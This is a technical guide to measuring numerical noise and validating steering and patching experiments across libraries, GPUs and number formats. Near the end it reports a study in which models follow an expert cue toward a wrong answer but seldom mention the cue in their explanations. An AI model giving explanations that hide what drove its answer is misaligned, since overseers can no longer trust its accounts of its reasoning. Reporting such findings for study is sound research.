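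Batch-invariant kernels are now available in common serving software, including SGLang (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *LLM-42* (2026) criticises them for slowing busy servers, where one request that needs them slows down every request in its batch. In its test, throughput fell by 56 per cent. That slowdown is usually acceptable for an experiment on a few hundred prompts.

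Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, converts each weight matrix from bf16 to fp32 just before using it, which takes 34 per cent less memory than running entirely in fp32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged across configurations.

HEAL, by Zhu and colleagues, is designed to give similar stability with less overhead. It splits an activation into a 16-bit number and a 16-bit remainder, multiplies each by the weights and adds the results. This recovers most of the precision of fp32 while using the GPU's fast 16-bit circuits. Zhu and colleagues tested it on five models and three types of GPU with 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. Answers differed from those of an fp32 reference run 8 to 17 per cent of the time in bf16, 4 to 6 per cent in fp16, 0.06 to 0.10 per cent with HEAL and at most 0.01 per cent in fp32.

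Cooper and colleagues argue that there is no level of numerical noise below which tokens stop changing. In 2.6 million generated tokens, the gap between the two highest logits was less than 0.1 for about 1 per cent of tokens and less than 0.001 for about one in 10,000, and the share kept falling in proportion to the gap. Reducing the noise tenfold should therefore reduce the number of changed tokens tenfold. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that noise below a certain threshold doesn't change a model's answer, so HEAL doesn't need to make the logits identical. Their own figures fit a proportional decrease better than a threshold. For Qwen3-14B, moving from fp16 to HEAL reduced the root-mean-square error before the unembedding by a factor of about 45 and the rate of changed answers by a factor of about 55.

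ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, adds numbers in a fixed order. Its kernels split each sum according to the shape of the matrices alone, regardless of the type of GPU, and they avoid tensor cores. In seven test multiplications, the results were identical to the last bit on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks, 31 to 100 per cent of bf16 answers differed between at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast the figure was at most 0.51 per cent. With ReproFuse it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, a single answer differed, and Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel on the H100.

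### Measuring the floor for one experiment

Most researchers will keep their usual kernels and measure the noise instead. They need only unedited runs for this, and they should finish it before looking at the results of the edit.

1. Run the unedited prompts twice in exactly the same batches and subtract the logits. The difference should be zero.
2. Give the edited runs the same batches, padding, number format, attention kernel and use of the cache as the unedited ones.
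3. Run the unedited prompts again at several other batch sizes. For each prompt, compute the differences between these runs with the same measure that will serve for the edit.
4. Choose a high percentile of these differences, or their maximum, as the noise floor.
5. Divide the edit's effect by the floor and report the ratio along with both numbers.

If the first step gives a nonzero result, something changed between the runs. The researcher should compare the token IDs first, because the input text may have changed. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, which looked like hardware noise until they held the date constant.

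Identical batches take some care to arrange. If 400 prompts run in batches of 32, the last batch contains only 16, and dropping one prompt from the edited run moves every later prompt. Padding the last batch with dummy prompts keeps its shape constant. *CoRun* (2026) applies the same principle to whole servers, because many ordinary kernels give a prompt the same result whatever else is in the batch, as long as every batch has the same shape. A server can also cut a long prompt into chunks or recompute part of the cache. *Vosti* (2026) lists both among the choices that should affect only speed but can alter results.

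If steering shortens some answers during generation, those requests finish early and the rest continue in a smaller batch than in the baseline. This changes the numerical noise for prompts that steering would not otherwise have affected. Running the same fixed text through the model with and without steering avoids this.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) replaced the activations of up to 12 neurons and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers. Every batch included an unedited copy of the prompt, so edited and unedited runs were compared within the same batch. Yavuz then remeasured 30 combinations of neurons per question with a different batch size and no cache, and took the largest disagreement as the noise floor. In bf16 it was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model.

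To test whether two neurons interact, Yavuz subtracted their separate effects from their joint effect, and counted the result only if it was at least three times the noise floor and at least 5 per cent of the full group's effect. A factor of three suits this calculation because it combines three measurements, and if each is wrong by up to the floor, the errors can add up to three times the floor. Yavuz found few interactions and states that noise could hide smaller ones.

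### Why a floor of zero is too low

Because repeated runs agree exactly, any non-zero logit change shows that the edit reached the logits, but not that the model responded to what the edit contained. Any small change to the residual stream makes some later values round up instead of down, and these differences spread through the remaining layers, as they do after a change of batch size. An edit that would leave the logits unchanged in exact arithmetic can therefore move bf16 logits by several steps. The logit differences between batch sizes give an idea of how large this rounding effect can be.

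*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, measured a difference in activations that each layer seemed to create. When the study repeated the calculation in fp32 from the same starting point, the difference shrank to between 14 and 23 per cent of its bf16 value and pointed in a mostly different direction. Most of the original difference was rounding error, which had looked like a real effect because it was so uniform across tasks.

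Varying the batch size is a convenient way to sample this noise. Khatri found that activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than those at 4 and 8, so each batch size gives a new sample of the noise, with no steady drift. Changing other parts of the set-up can increase the noise further. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), switching from eager to fused attention in bf16 changed the most affected logit by 2.08 on average and changed the greedy token on 8 per cent of prompts.

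| What differs between two unedited runs | Format | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*Factorized Context Attention*) | bf16 | 0 |
| Batch size 8 or 1 (*Factorized Context Attention*) | bf16 | Median 0.25 and maximum 1.75 in an option's score |
| Batch size and use of the cache (Yavuz) | bf16 | Maximum 0.125 to 0.5 in the effect on the gap |
| Eager or fused attention (*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*) | bf16 | 2.08 in the most affected logit, on average |
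| Type of GPU (Cooper and colleagues) | bf16 | Median 0.063 in the gap between the top two tokens |
| Type of GPU, with LayerCast (Cooper and colleagues) | fp32 | Median 0.00002 to 0.00004 in the same gap |

These figures come from different models and measures, so a researcher can't use one of them as a threshold. Each measure needs its own noise floor because, even in the same pair of runs, the largest logit change over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will nearly always exceed the change in the difference between two particular logits.

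Suppose the running example is one of 200 questions, and the researcher runs them all without the edit at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16. That gives three comparisons per question, or 600 differences in the logit gap. If 99 per cent of these differences are smaller than 0.25, the edit's shift of −0.5 is twice the size of the noise floor. If the largest difference were 1.75, as in *Factorized Context Attention*, the same shift would be less than a third of it, and the result on this one question would be weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

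Averaging over many questions can reveal a smaller effect than a single question can, because independent noise partly cancels. If the noise in each question's gap has a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over 400 questions has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √400 = 0.01. An average shift of 0.05 would then be detectable in the mean, but not on any single question. The noise floor for an average should therefore come from averages of unedited runs.

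Researchers can make the same comparison on activations. In bf16, Khatri found that changing the batch size moved the residual stream of the two 8-billion-parameter models by about 1 per cent of its length, which is as much as a weak steering edit does. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, while the edit lies along a single direction, v. If the noise were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, only 1/64 of its length would typically lie along any given direction. Khatri found that the noise is stronger in the directions in which activations normally vary most, so the researcher should project the difference between two unedited runs onto v and compare the result with the size of the edit.

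### Fixed tolerances

TransformerLens offers ready-made limits for comparing its logits with those of the Hugging Face version of a model:

| Format and attention | Expected largest difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager | Below 0.00005; 0.0001 or more is suspicious |
| fp32, PyTorch's fused attention | Below 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager | Below 0.01 |

The fp32 limits agree with other measurements. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* found that eager and fused attention agreed to within 0.0001 in every logit. The bf16 limit is harder to defend. *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a vision model, states that neighbouring bf16 values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart.

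| Size of the logit | Distance to the next bf16 number |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.0156 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 |

If a model stores its logits in bf16, any logit above 2 either stays exactly the same or changes by more than 0.01. Two programs can therefore meet a limit of 0.01 only if these logits are identical bit for bit, which is rare when the programs differ. The Hugging Face forum post *Why does `generate` in `LlamaForCausalLM` give me slightly lower logits than __call__?* reports a typical case, in which computing the logits for one prompt in two ways with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave highest values of 18.125 and 18.25. The difference of 0.125 is the smallest that bf16 allows at this size, but it is more than 12 times the limit.

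At the next position, two tokens had the same logit, 20.875. Ties are common in bf16, and different functions may break them differently, so the chosen token can change even when the logits don't. Yavuz therefore did not count a tie as a changed answer.

No single tolerance suits every model, because the spacing between adjacent bf16 values grows with the size of the logits, which differs between models. Computing the last multiplication in fp32 gives finer values, but the residual stream it uses still contains numerical noise from earlier layers. A tolerance expressed in bf16 steps works better across models than one expressed in logits, and a noise floor measured on the model itself is better still.

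A tolerance that is too strict can also make a sound experiment inconclusive. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* used a control vector whose length had to match that of the steering vector to within 0.001 per cent. After conversion to bf16, the lengths differed by about 0.01 per cent, so the paper had to report the test as inconclusive. A difference that small is unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour.

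### Repeating the comparison in fp64

When a difference is too small to judge by its size, TransformerLens recommends recomputing both sides in fp64. An fp32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an fp64 number has 53, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 540 million. A difference of 0.0002 between two programs in fp32 should fall to about 0.0000000000004 if it was rounding noise. If it comes from a wrong constant in one program's normalisation, it stays near 0.0002, because extra precision doesn't correct the constant.

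Runs with and without an intervention are supposed to differ, so a logit change that keeps its size in fp64 is an effect of the edit, while one that nearly vanishes was mostly rounding error. Suppose an edit moves the logit gap by 0.125 in bf16. If the shift is 0.11 in fp64, the effect is real. If it is 0.003, nearly all of the original shift was noise, although a small effect remains. An edit too small to change the stored bf16 activations may also take effect only in fp64, so the researcher should check the saved activations in both formats.

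The test works only if the whole computation uses the higher precision. Zhu and colleagues report that normalisation and softmax kernels convert their inputs to fp32. If the model's code does this even in an fp64 run, the noise will shrink much less than expected, and the researcher could mistake what remains for a bug. Zhu and colleagues also found that an attention kernel in vLLM silently used TF32 in a nominally fp32 run. TF32 takes up as much memory as fp32 but is only as precise as fp16, and with it 2 to 4 per cent of answers still differed from the reference. According to Cooper and colleagues, PyTorch's switch for turning off TF32 does not affect kernels written in Triton, a separate language for GPU programs, so the researcher has to set the precision inside those kernels.

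An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes for its weights alone in fp64, and many GPUs compute slowly in that format. A few short prompts are enough for the test, though, and they can run on a CPU. fp32 is usually enough to tell whether a bf16 effect is noise, because its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than those of bf16. The rounding errors of fp16 are only eight times smaller, and its smaller range can make a model fail. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, every logit was "not a number".

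## Repeating the experiment in other software and on other hardware

Rerunning an experiment in higher precision doesn't correct a mistake in the hook. A hook that steers layer 15 instead of layer 16 will still do so in fp64. Writing the hook separately for another library can expose the mistake because the two versions will usually disagree, but it won't expose a mistake in anything they share.

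### What two implementations share

Two libraries typically load the same weights and tokenizer, and the researcher usually gives them the same prompts, positions, steering vector and scoring script. An error in any of these can affect both runs without making their results disagree. For example, if the vector comes from the wrong entry of `hidden_states`, both libraries add the wrong vector at the intended place and their logit changes agree. If the prompts lack the model's chat template, both libraries process the same unusual input.

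As a rough illustration, suppose 5 per cent of experiments contain a shared error that removes the effect, and each hook has a separate 10 per cent chance of not working. With one implementation, coding errors produce a zero in 14.5 per cent of experiments. With two, they produce matching zeros in 6.0 per cent. A third implementation lowers the figure only to 5.1 per cent, because nearly all the risk that remains after the second is in the shared parts.

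Some of the shared steps are therefore worth redoing. The researcher can recompute v from the original prompts in the second library and compare its direction and length with those of the saved vector. This catches a wrong layer only if the second version finds the layer by a different method, for example by hooking the module that the experiment will edit instead of taking an entry from a list.

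### Whose code runs the model

Some interpretability libraries run a model with their own code, and others use an existing implementation. Until version 3, TransformerLens used HookedTransformer, which reimplements every architecture in one common form. Dumas points out that this gives all models the same module names but requires manual work for each architecture and can introduce differences from the original. The TransformerLens project now calls any such difference "a latent source of bugs". HookedTransformer's replacement, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's code and attaches hooks through a small adapter for each architecture. NNsight also runs the Hugging Face code, and nnterp adds common module names on top of NNsight.

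| Library | Code that runs the model | What agreement with a plain PyTorch hook on a Hugging Face model tests |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | TransformerLens' own | The hook and the forward pass |
| TransformerBridge | Hugging Face's | The hook |
| NNsight and nnterp | Hugging Face's | The hook |
| vLLM-Lens and interp-engine | vLLM's, by default | The hook and the forward pass |

The move to TransformerBridge made TransformerLens more faithful to the Hugging Face models but less useful as a second implementation. If Hugging Face's code has an error in the attention mask, TransformerBridge and nnterp will both have the same error, so their results will agree despite it. HookedTransformer is more independent, but TransformerLens' *Special Cases* says that the next major version will remove it.

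For current models, a vLLM-based tool is therefore often the best available comparison. *vLLM-Lens* describes a plug-in that can steer and record the residual stream. The plug-in reads where each request begins in vLLM's combined batch and applies each steering vector only to the request it was meant for. In its developers' benchmark, which generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B while saving activations from one layer, the plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers caution that they had optimised the plug-in on the cluster used for the benchmark. Given the difference in speed, it makes sense to run the whole experiment in vLLM and repeat fifty prompts in transformers.

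vLLM-Lens also has to deal with a problem that can't arise on one GPU. When several GPUs each compute part of every layer, each keeps its own copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens steers every copy but records only one, since the copies should be identical. If a home-made hook steered only the copy that it recorded, the saved activations would show the full edit at that layer while the other GPUs continued with the unedited stream. Repeating a few prompts on a single GPU would expose the error.

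### The same probabilities from different activations

Two libraries can give the same output probabilities and still have different activations, because a library may rewrite the weights when it loads a model. *further comments*, an explanatory file from the TransformerLens repository, derives the main changes. After layer normalisation has centred and rescaled the residual stream to give x, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale w and adds a learned offset b. A linear layer with matrix W and bias c then reads the result. With diag(w) for the matrix that has w on its diagonal, the two steps combine into one:

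(x · diag(w) + b)W + c = x(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

HookedTransformer stores the two bracketed terms on the right as the linear layer's new weights and bias, and drops w and b from the normalisation. The layer's output is the same apart from rounding, but a hook on the normalisation module records x instead of the original model's x · diag(w) + b.

A steering vector u extracted at that point in the processed model corresponds to u · diag(w) in the original model. If w is 0.1 for some coordinate, adding u unchanged to the original model makes the edit ten times too large there. The offset b cancels when the researcher subtracts one activation from another, but a patch that copies a whole activation between libraries has to include b.

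Folding doesn't change the residual stream, but HookedTransformer also centres the weights of every component that writes to the stream. This replaces the stream h with h minus the mean of its coordinates, which the library can do because full layer normalisation discards that mean anyway. Adding αv has the same effect with or without centring, but ablation can give different results.

Suppose a stream has four coordinates, h = (5, 3, 3, 1), and a hook removes its component along v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

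| | Original weights | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the edit | (5, 3, 3, 1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Stream after the edit | (0, 3, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| After the next layer subtracts the mean | (−1.75, 1.25, 1.25, −0.75) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5) |

Both hooks apply the intervention as specified, but the next layer receives vectors that point in different directions. The researcher can fix this by subtracting the mean of v from v and rescaling the result to length one before using it in either library. The stream is also longer with the original weights (6.6) than with the centred ones (2.8), so a strength set at 10 per cent of that length is more than twice as large with the original weights.

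Centring the residual stream would change the output of models with RMSNorm, so a library has to skip that step for them. It can still fold the normalisation scales into the weights.

Ablating an attention head can also give a different result after HookedTransformer processes the weights. In GPT-2, each head adds a constant bias to the values it reads. The head's attention weights sum to one, so this constant passes unchanged into its output. Processing moves the constant into the bias of the whole attention block, so setting the head's output to zero removes the constant in the original model but not in the processed one. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset avoids the discrepancy, because the average includes the constant whenever the output does.

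Upgrading TransformerLens can introduce these differences. HookedTransformer folds and centres the weights by default, while TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who changes only the loading line when moving to version 3 may therefore apply vectors computed with the earlier version to a model with different activations. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the original weights for comparisons with Hugging Face and the processed weights for attributing logits to components. Because `enable_compatibility_mode()` changes the weights in place, the researcher must reload the model to restore the originals.

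The same hook name can refer to different tensors in different models. In compatibility mode, hooks such as `hook_mlp_in` normally read the residual stream before normalisation, but in OLMo 2 and other models that normalise after a block instead of before it, they read the stream after the attention block.

### Finding the first disagreement

A difference at one stage makes the later stages hard to interpret, so the researcher should compare two libraries in this order:

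1. Compare the token IDs, then decode them and read the text.
2. Compare the logits without any edit.
3. Compare the activations layer by layer, including the layer that the experiment will edit.
4. Compare the change that the edit causes in each library.

The simplest way to ensure that both libraries receive the same tokens is to tokenise once and pass the IDs to both. The researcher still has to read the decoded text, because both libraries could be receiving the same wrong tokens. If one library centres its logits, the researcher should compare log-probabilities instead.

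TransformerLens describes how to trace a mismatch to its source. The TransformerLens and Hugging Face models both run in fp32 with eager attention, without dropout and, at first, without weight processing. The researcher compares the embeddings, then the residual stream after each layer, until they differ. If the stream matches after layer 11 but not after layer 12, the error is in layer 12. The researcher then compares the values within that layer in the order they are computed: the normalised input, the attention block's queries, keys and values, its output, and the feed-forward block's output. Hugging Face's models don't return all of these, so the researcher has to add hooks for some.

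In Llama and many other Hugging Face models, the last entry of `hidden_states` has already passed through the final normalisation, so a mismatch with the other library's residual stream after the last layer is expected and harmless.

TransformerLens lists common symptoms and their likely causes. Three of them show why the length of the test text and the size of the logits matter.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
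|---|---|
| The queries, keys and values are close, but the logits are wrong everywhere | Wrong settings for rotary position encoding |
| The embeddings and the first layer's outputs are wrong | Missing scaling of the embeddings, as in Gemma |
| The logits are flat or saturated at the extremes | Missing soft cap on the logits |

Rotary position encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. An error in this rotation doesn't show up in activations recorded before it. It doesn't show up in a one-token text either, because a single token can attend only to itself. The comparison therefore has to include longer texts, and a few errors appear only in much longer ones. For example, if a library fails to apply a sliding attention window of 4,096 tokens, its results are still correct for every shorter text.

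Gemma multiplies its embeddings by a constant before the first layer. Leaving out that factor gives the residual stream a much smaller norm at the start, which makes the embedding smaller relative to what the layers add to it.

A missing soft cap is the most serious of the three for an intervention study, because it changes the measured effect as well as the baseline. A soft cap limits a logit z to a maximum size C:

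capped z = C · tanh(z / C)

With a cap of 30 and a raw logit of 24, raising the raw logit by 0.1 raises the capped logit by 0.056. In a library without the cap, the measured effect would be almost twice as large.

If the models match without weight processing but not with it, the forward pass is sound and the error is in the processing. The advice in TransformerLens is to switch the individual steps on and off to find the one that introduces the difference. Loading a modified model can also overwrite its settings. A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* gives code for loading such a model into HookedTransformer. The code resets ε, the normally small constant in the normalisation, by hand because TransformerLens overwrites it. A very large ε disables the rescaling by making the divisor nearly constant, so restoring the usual value would bring the rescaling back.

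In a mixture-of-experts model, the difference between two libraries' activations can jump from one layer to the next even without a bug. Each layer sends a token to a few of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the layer selects, and the activations then differ by far more than the original rounding difference. In TransformerLens, the errors in Mixtral's logits varied more than usual for this reason, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. Comparing the experts selected in both libraries shows whether a jump has this cause.

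### Comparing the effect of the edit

In the running example, the logit gap falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Suppose a second library gives 0.81 without the edit and 0.30 with it. The unedited gaps differ by 0.06, but the edit changes the gap by −0.50 in the first library and −0.51 in the second. Subtracting within each library removes any constant difference between the libraries. Rounding noise doesn't cancel fully, so the remaining disagreement of 0.01 has to be compared with the noise floor.

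The edited and unedited runs need to come from the same program, because switching programs can itself change the probabilities. *vLLM-Lens* describes a common older workflow in which researchers generated text with vLLM and then switched to transformers to work on the activations. Someone working this way could easily take the baseline from vLLM and the steered run from transformers. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user ran the same unedited 1.5-billion-parameter model in both programs in bf16. vLLM gave the token "not" a probability of 0.512 and transformers gave it 0.548. The median difference over the tokens compared was about 0.0001, but the largest was 0.089, which is bigger than many steering effects.

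The user suspected vLLM's softmax and recalculated the probabilities from vLLM's logits. The largest difference fell only to 0.063, so most of the difference was already in the logits. The user reported that in fp32 the relative errors in the log-probabilities were below 1 per cent. This suggests that rounding caused the difference, although nobody in the thread identified the operation responsible.

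A scatter plot of one library's shift against the other's, with one point per question, can reveal differences that the average shift hides. If both libraries apply the same edit, the points lie near the diagonal. If the second library adds the vector twice, its shifts are about twice as large, at least for small edits. If it steers only the first prompt in every batch of eight, one point in eight lies near the diagonal and the others have zero shift in that library.

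### The validation of interp-engine

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has made this kind of comparison on a large scale. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) announced interp-engine on 31 August 2026. This open-source software runs the site's activation recording and steering. It uses vLLM by default and gives 34 points in the model the same names across architectures. According to Lin, the developers validated more than 50 models against Hugging Face's transformers and other interpretability engines, and intend to repeat the comparisons periodically. They say they found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them.

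Lin doesn't name the engines or the errors, so researchers can't tell from the announcement whether their own earlier results are affected. The claim is plausible, given how many settings a reimplementation can get wrong, and the repository includes the validation scripts so others can repeat the comparisons. The comparison with transformers is the most informative part, because vLLM has its own code for the forward pass. But it doesn't validate a particular researcher's edit, which may use the wrong position or vector even if the engine computes everything else correctly.

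When two engines disagree, at least one differs from the model as its developers trained it, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Researchers usually treat Hugging Face's version as the reference, but the developers' own code is a better reference if they published it.

### Bugs found after publication

OpenAI found an error of this kind in neuron activations from GPT-2 models, which it had published in 2023 with explanations written by GPT-4. According to a correction dated 30 August 2023, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, OpenAI had run the models with an optimised version of GELU, the function that produces a neuron's activation, instead of GPT-2's original one. In GPT-2 small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was wrong by more than 0.17. OpenAI reports that the model's behaviour was very similar under both versions,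 so a comparison of generated text could have missed the error. This is a good reason to compare activations even when the outputs agree.

An implementation error had larger consequences for ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by editing its weights rather than its activations. Some single edits made the model collapse and lose its general abilities, which looked like a weakness of the method. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the collapse to the original implementation. With rewritten code, the changes to the weights were orders of magnitude smaller, and GPT-J did not collapse after 5,000 edits in a row.

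*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined how the code computes a key, the vector used to identify the subject of the fact in the edited layer. Using keys averaged over prompts with random text in front kept the model stable, but in the cases that had previously collapsed, the model then failed to learn the new fact. The test prompts had no random text in front, so their keys didn't match those used in the edit. Adding such a prefix to the test prompts raised the success rate on the edited fact to 100 per cent in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, though success on the study's test of generalisation was lower, at 17 and 33 per cent. The corrected edit thus seemed to fail largely because it was made under one set of conditions and tested under another. The same mismatch can occur when a steering vector is moved between libraries.

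Other bugs leave the published result mostly intact. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* released networks that split the residual stream into features. Within a day, a reader found an error in the method meant to revive features that had stopped responding during training. The code computed exp(ReLU(x)) instead of exp(x). When a feature is inactive, x is negative, so ReLU(x) is zero and the result is always 1, which gives the feature's input weights no signal to learn from. Follow-up experiments confirmed that the method hadn't worked as intended but showed that the released networks were still quite good.

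These corrections show that errors can go unnoticed until someone else reads or rewrites the code, even when the results look reasonable. None of the corrections turned a published null result into an effect.

### A second GPU

Repeating an experiment on other hardware mainly tests whether the effect depends on one machine's kernels and settings. Because numerical noise alone can change the generated text, the researcher should run the same token IDs through the edited and unedited models on each GPU, then compare the shift in the logit gap across GPUs.

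A different machine can also change which code runs. If one GPU doesn't support Flash Attention, the program may fall back to eager attention, and an edit to the attention weights may then work only on that GPU. Changing the number of GPUs tests whether the edit reaches every copy of the residual stream.

Suppose the researcher measures the average shift in the logit gap over the same 200 questions in two libraries and on two types of GPU, and the noise floor for that average is 0.05.

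| Library 1, GPU 1 | Library 1, GPU 2 | Library 2, GPU 1 | Library 2, GPU 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.49 | The effect doesn't depend on either library or GPU |
| −0.50 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 | The libraries apply different edits, or library 2's baseline contains the edit |
| −0.50 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.49 | Library 1 runs different code on GPU 2 |
| −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.51 | −0.12 | Something that both libraries use differs between the machines, such as the prompts, a software package or the number format |
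| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The model is insensitive to this edit, or a shared error removes the effect |

The result in the second row could come from an error in library 1, whose hook could be steering the wrong position and producing an effect that the intended edit wouldn't have. The researcher therefore has to check the saved activations in both libraries. If both show αv at the intended place, the next step is to rule out differences in weight processing.

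Zero effect in all four runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run used the same vector and prompts. A liveness check in each library rules out hooks that do nothing, but a huge random vector would pass it as easily as the correct one. The researcher still has to recompute the vector v separately and confirm that the experiment can detect an intervention already known to work.

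## Controls that show the experiment could have found an effect

*Same size, different mind*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a null result that passed every control even though the edit was far too weak. The experiment used concept injection, in which the researcher adds the vector for a concept, such as the ocean, to the residual stream and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. A trial succeeds if the model says yes and names the concept. bamdad ran 216 trials on each of several Qwen2.5 models and got no successes, even in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where other researchers had reported the effect. Control trials with no injection, or with a random vector of the same length, also produced no successes. A positive control confirmed that the grading model would accept an ideal answer.

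bamdad then measured how much the injection changed the next-token probabilities. The KL divergence was 0.012 for the concept vector and 0.009 for a random one. The strength had come from a separate study that tuned it for coherent text, and it was 4 to 18 times weaker than in the experiment bamdad was trying to reproduce. bamdad switched to that experiment's usual strength, twice the length of the raw concept vector, and tried no other value. Coder-32B then succeeded in 5 of 216 trials, while both controls stayed at zero.

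Five successes in 216 trials are weak evidence for the effect. bamdad's 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 2.8 per cent probably reflects only the spread among three batches of 72 trials, since one and two successes in 72 round to 1.4 and 2.8 per cent. The usual interval is about 1.0 to 5.3 per cent, and Fisher's exact test of 5 successes against 0 gives a p-value of 0.06. But whether or not the effect is real, the first null result was uninformative, because the injection had hardly changed the model's predictions.

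The positive control did not detect this because it started from a finished answer and skipped the injection. A control can only detect faults in the steps it runs.

| Control | What the researcher runs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | One deliberately huge edit | The code can change the output | Whether the experiment can detect the tested strength |
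| Positive control | An edit already known to work, through the same hook and scoring | The experiment can detect an effect of that size | Whether it can detect a smaller effect |
| Strength sweep | A planned series of positive and negative strengths | How the effect grows and whether it reverses | Whether the effect depends on the vector's content |
| Matched null | The same kind of edit without the information under test | How much of the effect a similar edit would also cause | Other differences between the two edits, such as their size |

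### A huge edit and a small one

Suppose the edit in the running example has strength 8 and lowers the logit gap by 0.5. If its effect grows in proportion to its strength, the edit would need to be eight times as strong, at 64, to change the answer to a question with a gap of 4. A liveness check at strength 200 easily changes that answer, but at strength 8 every question with a gap that large keeps its original answer.

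If researchers respond to a null result by raising the strength until the output changes, they will nearly always find a change, because a large enough edit changes the output whatever the vector contains. A lesser problem is that each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If that chance is 5 per cent per test, ten independent tests produce at least one false positive 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower because tests at neighbouring strengths are not independent.

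bamdad's correction was safer because the new strength came from the original experiment. Still, the null result prompted it. A researcher who made several reasonable corrections and stopped at the first one that worked would also be searching, so a paper should list every correction and its result. Another option is to choose the strength on a separate set of questions and then test it once on new ones.

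### Finding a positive control

A good positive control uses the same layer, positions, prompts and measure as the edit under test. Its effect should be about the size of the smallest effect the researcher cares about. If a known vector shifts the logit difference by 2, the researcher can scale the vector down until its effect is no longer detectable. If a shift of 0.2 is detectable but a shift of 0.1 is not, a null result for another vector rules out effects well above 0.2, but not one of 0.05.

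When no working vector is available, the researcher can make one from the gradient g of the logit gap at the edited place. A small edit δ shifts the gap by about g · δ, which is at most ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖, and an edit along g reaches this limit. If that edit doesn't produce a detectable shift, no other small edit of the same length at that place will. The gradient differs between prompts, so the researcher has to compute it for each one.

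### Sweeping in both directions

Running −α as well as +α helps to separate the vector's own push from general damage. If f(α) is the shift in the logit gap at strength α, it splits into two parts:

reversing part = (f(α) − f(−α)) / 2

non-reversing part = (f(α) + f(−α)) / 2

| Strength | Shift at +α | Shift at −α | Reversing part | Non-reversing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.225 | +0.175 | −0.200 | −0.025 |
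| 8 | −0.500 | +0.300 | −0.400 | −0.100 |

In this made-up example, doubling the strength doubles the reversing part and quadruples the non-reversing part, as expected for small edits. The non-reversing part shrinks the gap whichever direction the edit is applied in, as damage typically does. On a question where the model prefers B, the gap is negative, so damage should raise it towards zero.

The effect of a random vector usually has a part that reverses too, because the vector is rarely exactly at right angles to g. The sweep therefore needs a matched null at each strength. The researcher should also fix the strengths in advance and report all of them. A one-sided result doesn't prove damage, because some real effects don't reverse. For example, the model may already behave as far as possible in one direction.

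### Three kinds of matched null

The simplest matched null is a random vector of the same length as the tested vector. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along g, so the tested vector can easily have a larger effect. A random vector also tends to miss the directions in which activations normally vary, but drawing it with the same covariance as the activations corrects for that. Several random vectors are needed because any one of them may happen to have an unusually large or small effect. If the tested vector were no different from the random ones, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors with a probability of 1 in 20.

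For a direction fitted to labelled data, a stricter null is to repeat the whole fit with shuffled labels. The equivalent for patching is a neutral donor, a prompt that supplies activations of the same kind without the information under test. It should be the same length as the original prompt so that the patched positions line up.

### A cue that changes the answer

Eftekharizadeh's study shows how much the choice of null can matter. It tests whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a cue, a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time without the cue.

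| Model | Rise in choosing the named wrong option | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

The large rise makes any later null result more informative. If the cue had barely affected the answers, finding no trace of it in the explanations would have meant little, so Eftekharizadeh chose this wording over others.

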